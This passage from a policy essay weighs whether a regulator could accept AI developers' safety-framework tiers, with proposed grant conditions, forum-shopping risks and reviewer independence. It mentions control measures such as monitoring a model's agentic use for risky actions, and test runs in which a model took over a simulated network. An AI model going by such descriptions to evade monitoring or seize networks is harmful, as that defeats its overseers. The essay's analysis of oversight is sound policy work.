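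Even Tier 3 in OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework might not be equivalent to Critical. It repeats the Critical cyber wording, so the trigger matches. But the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it does not require a halt during development. A regulator that accepted Tier 3 in place of Critical would lose the protection that applies before release.

The regulator would also have to decide whether to compare the frameworks' text or the companies' practice. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it paused the internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent for risky actions, including during training. A rival might match those measures without promising a halt in its framework, or promise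 a halt without matching the measures.

The regulator could still use another party's test results. If the UK AI Security Institute tested an Anthropic model on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and the model took over the network in every run, the regulator could use that result to classify the model under its own rule. It would not need a finding about Anthropic's policy or have to build a network itself.

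Shared tests could also make companies act at the same point. Anterola and colleagues argue that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered safeguards if, in April 2026, both companies had required them after any success on The Last Ones, an easier British network. But a regulator that accepted a test result without accepting the tier would get a classification and no safeguards. Without legal power over Anthropic, it would know that the model was dangerous but have no commitment from the company about what to do next.

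### Conditions for a grant

If Anthropic supplied the missing evidence and passed the checks, the regulator could accept its tier for known biological and chemical weapons on terms such as these:

| Condition | Possible terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test set | The same tests and settings for every new model, with a replacement once all the leading models pass a test | Two companies' results are otherwise hard to compare |
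| Notice of changes | 30 days before any change that could delay or weaken safeguards | Anthropic may now publish a change on the day it takes effect |
| Inspection | Full safeguards reports, and permission to attack the filters and examine security | The public versions leave out important details |
| Expiry date | Six months, or the release of a significantly more capable model if that comes first | Anthropic reports on risk at least every six months, so each renewal would have new evidence |
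| Right to suspend | Immediately, for this tier alone, with written reasons | A joint committee could take weeks to agree that a filter had failed |

Six months is short by the standards of food or aviation, but the facts behind a biological finding can change even when no framework is revised. Anterola and colleagues warn that the barriers AI has affected least, such as laboratory skill, are weakening as design tools and laboratory automation improve.

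Suspension would bring Anthropic's models back under the regulator's own tier, so the company would have to add any missing safeguards or withdraw the models. Suspension works only while a developer controls its model, so a grant should exclude models with published weights. The exclusion would matter more for Google DeepMind, whose framework lets it accept lower security if it judges that the benefits of releasing weights openly outweigh the risks.

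The grant should also exclude any clause that lets a developer weaken its safeguards because a rival's are worse, since another company's carelessness does not raise the amount of risk the regulator accepts.

### Incentives and secrecy

One objection to recognition is that it allows forum shopping, where a developer seeks approval wherever it is easiest to get. The one-way condition blocks the simplest version of this. If a lenient country's framework flagged only models 1 and 2 of the ten, a developer could get model 3 approved there, but a regulator using B would refuse to recognize that framework because it misses models 3 and 4.

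Preventing developers from shopping for a lenient regulator is harder. Suppose five regulators can each grant recognition that binds the others, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly accepting a weak tier. If their errors are independent, a developer that applies to all five has a 41 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Most of that advantage would disappear if each grant bound only the regulator that made it and applicants had to disclose earlier refusals.

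Recognition could also lead strict frameworks to relax towards the weakest one. Framework A could stop flagging models 5 and 6 and still keep B's recognition, so it gains nothing from being stricter than B. A could have relaxed without recognition too, and with recognition it would at least lose the grant if it stopped flagging model 4. But that limit holds only if B does not relax as well. A level set by a regulator is therefore a safer benchmark than a rival company's, which competition may push down.

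Findings could also raise standards. A trusted judge that had examined every competitor might provide the evidence that would require Anthropic to match its competitors' safeguards on highly capable models.

The judge may also come to depend on the companies it judges. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having financial interests in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and says they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. But it chooses the reviewers itself, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A regulator could keep the same rules, choose the reviewers, and pay them from a levy on all developers. The regulator might have few to choose from, since Anthropic says no organizations are yet well established in this kind of review. These rules also would not prevent a government from granting or withdrawing recognition for diplomatic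 reasons, as the EU did with Swiss exchanges.

Published reasons would help expose a captured judge, but they can't include everything. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by letting reviewers see everything the law allows it to share and having them say publicly whether the redactions in the published report affect their disagreements with it. But export controls and national-security rules can restrict what a company shares, and they are likely to be strictest for a foreign regulator. A foreign regulator can test the filters without access to secrets by hiring people to attack them through the public product and counting how often they succeed. It can't check protection against theft that way, so it would have to trust an inspector in the developer's own country.

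### Who should decide

A national regulator is best placed to decide how much remaining risk to accept, because it answers to the people who bear that risk. It can also demand documents and penalize a developer that hides a change. But it may lack technical staff, and each regulator would have to repeat the others' work. If ten regulators each judged three developers' tiers every six months, they would make 60 decisions a year.

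A body accredited by regulators could do the technical part once for all of them. It could classify the shared set of models under each framework, attack the filters, and report the results without saying whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Anthropic suggests that, in the shorter run, auditors or standards organizations could review developers' safety arguments through voluntary arrangements. But such a body cannot force a developer to disclose anything, and if developers pay it and can switch to a competitor, it has a reason to be lenient.

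*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying jurisdictions instead of companies or models. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international organization would check whether its rules and enforcement met a common minimum. Members could refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialized chips to them. Because a lenient country would lose trade, this would discourage forum shopping more strongly than any condition a single regulator could attach.

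Certification would not settle whether two tiers are equivalent. Countries using frameworks A and B could both meet the minimum, and B would still miss models 5 and 6. The countries would have to treat the minimum as enough, which is harmonization, or compare the tiers anyway. The scheme would also need the countries where most leading developers are based to join, and neither the United States nor China signed September's call for international standards.

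For Anthropic's biological tier, an accredited body could classify the models and test the filters, and the regulator would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Neither could easily check from abroad how well Anthropic protects its weights, but under jurisdiction certification a foreign regulator could rely on a certified American inspector's report.
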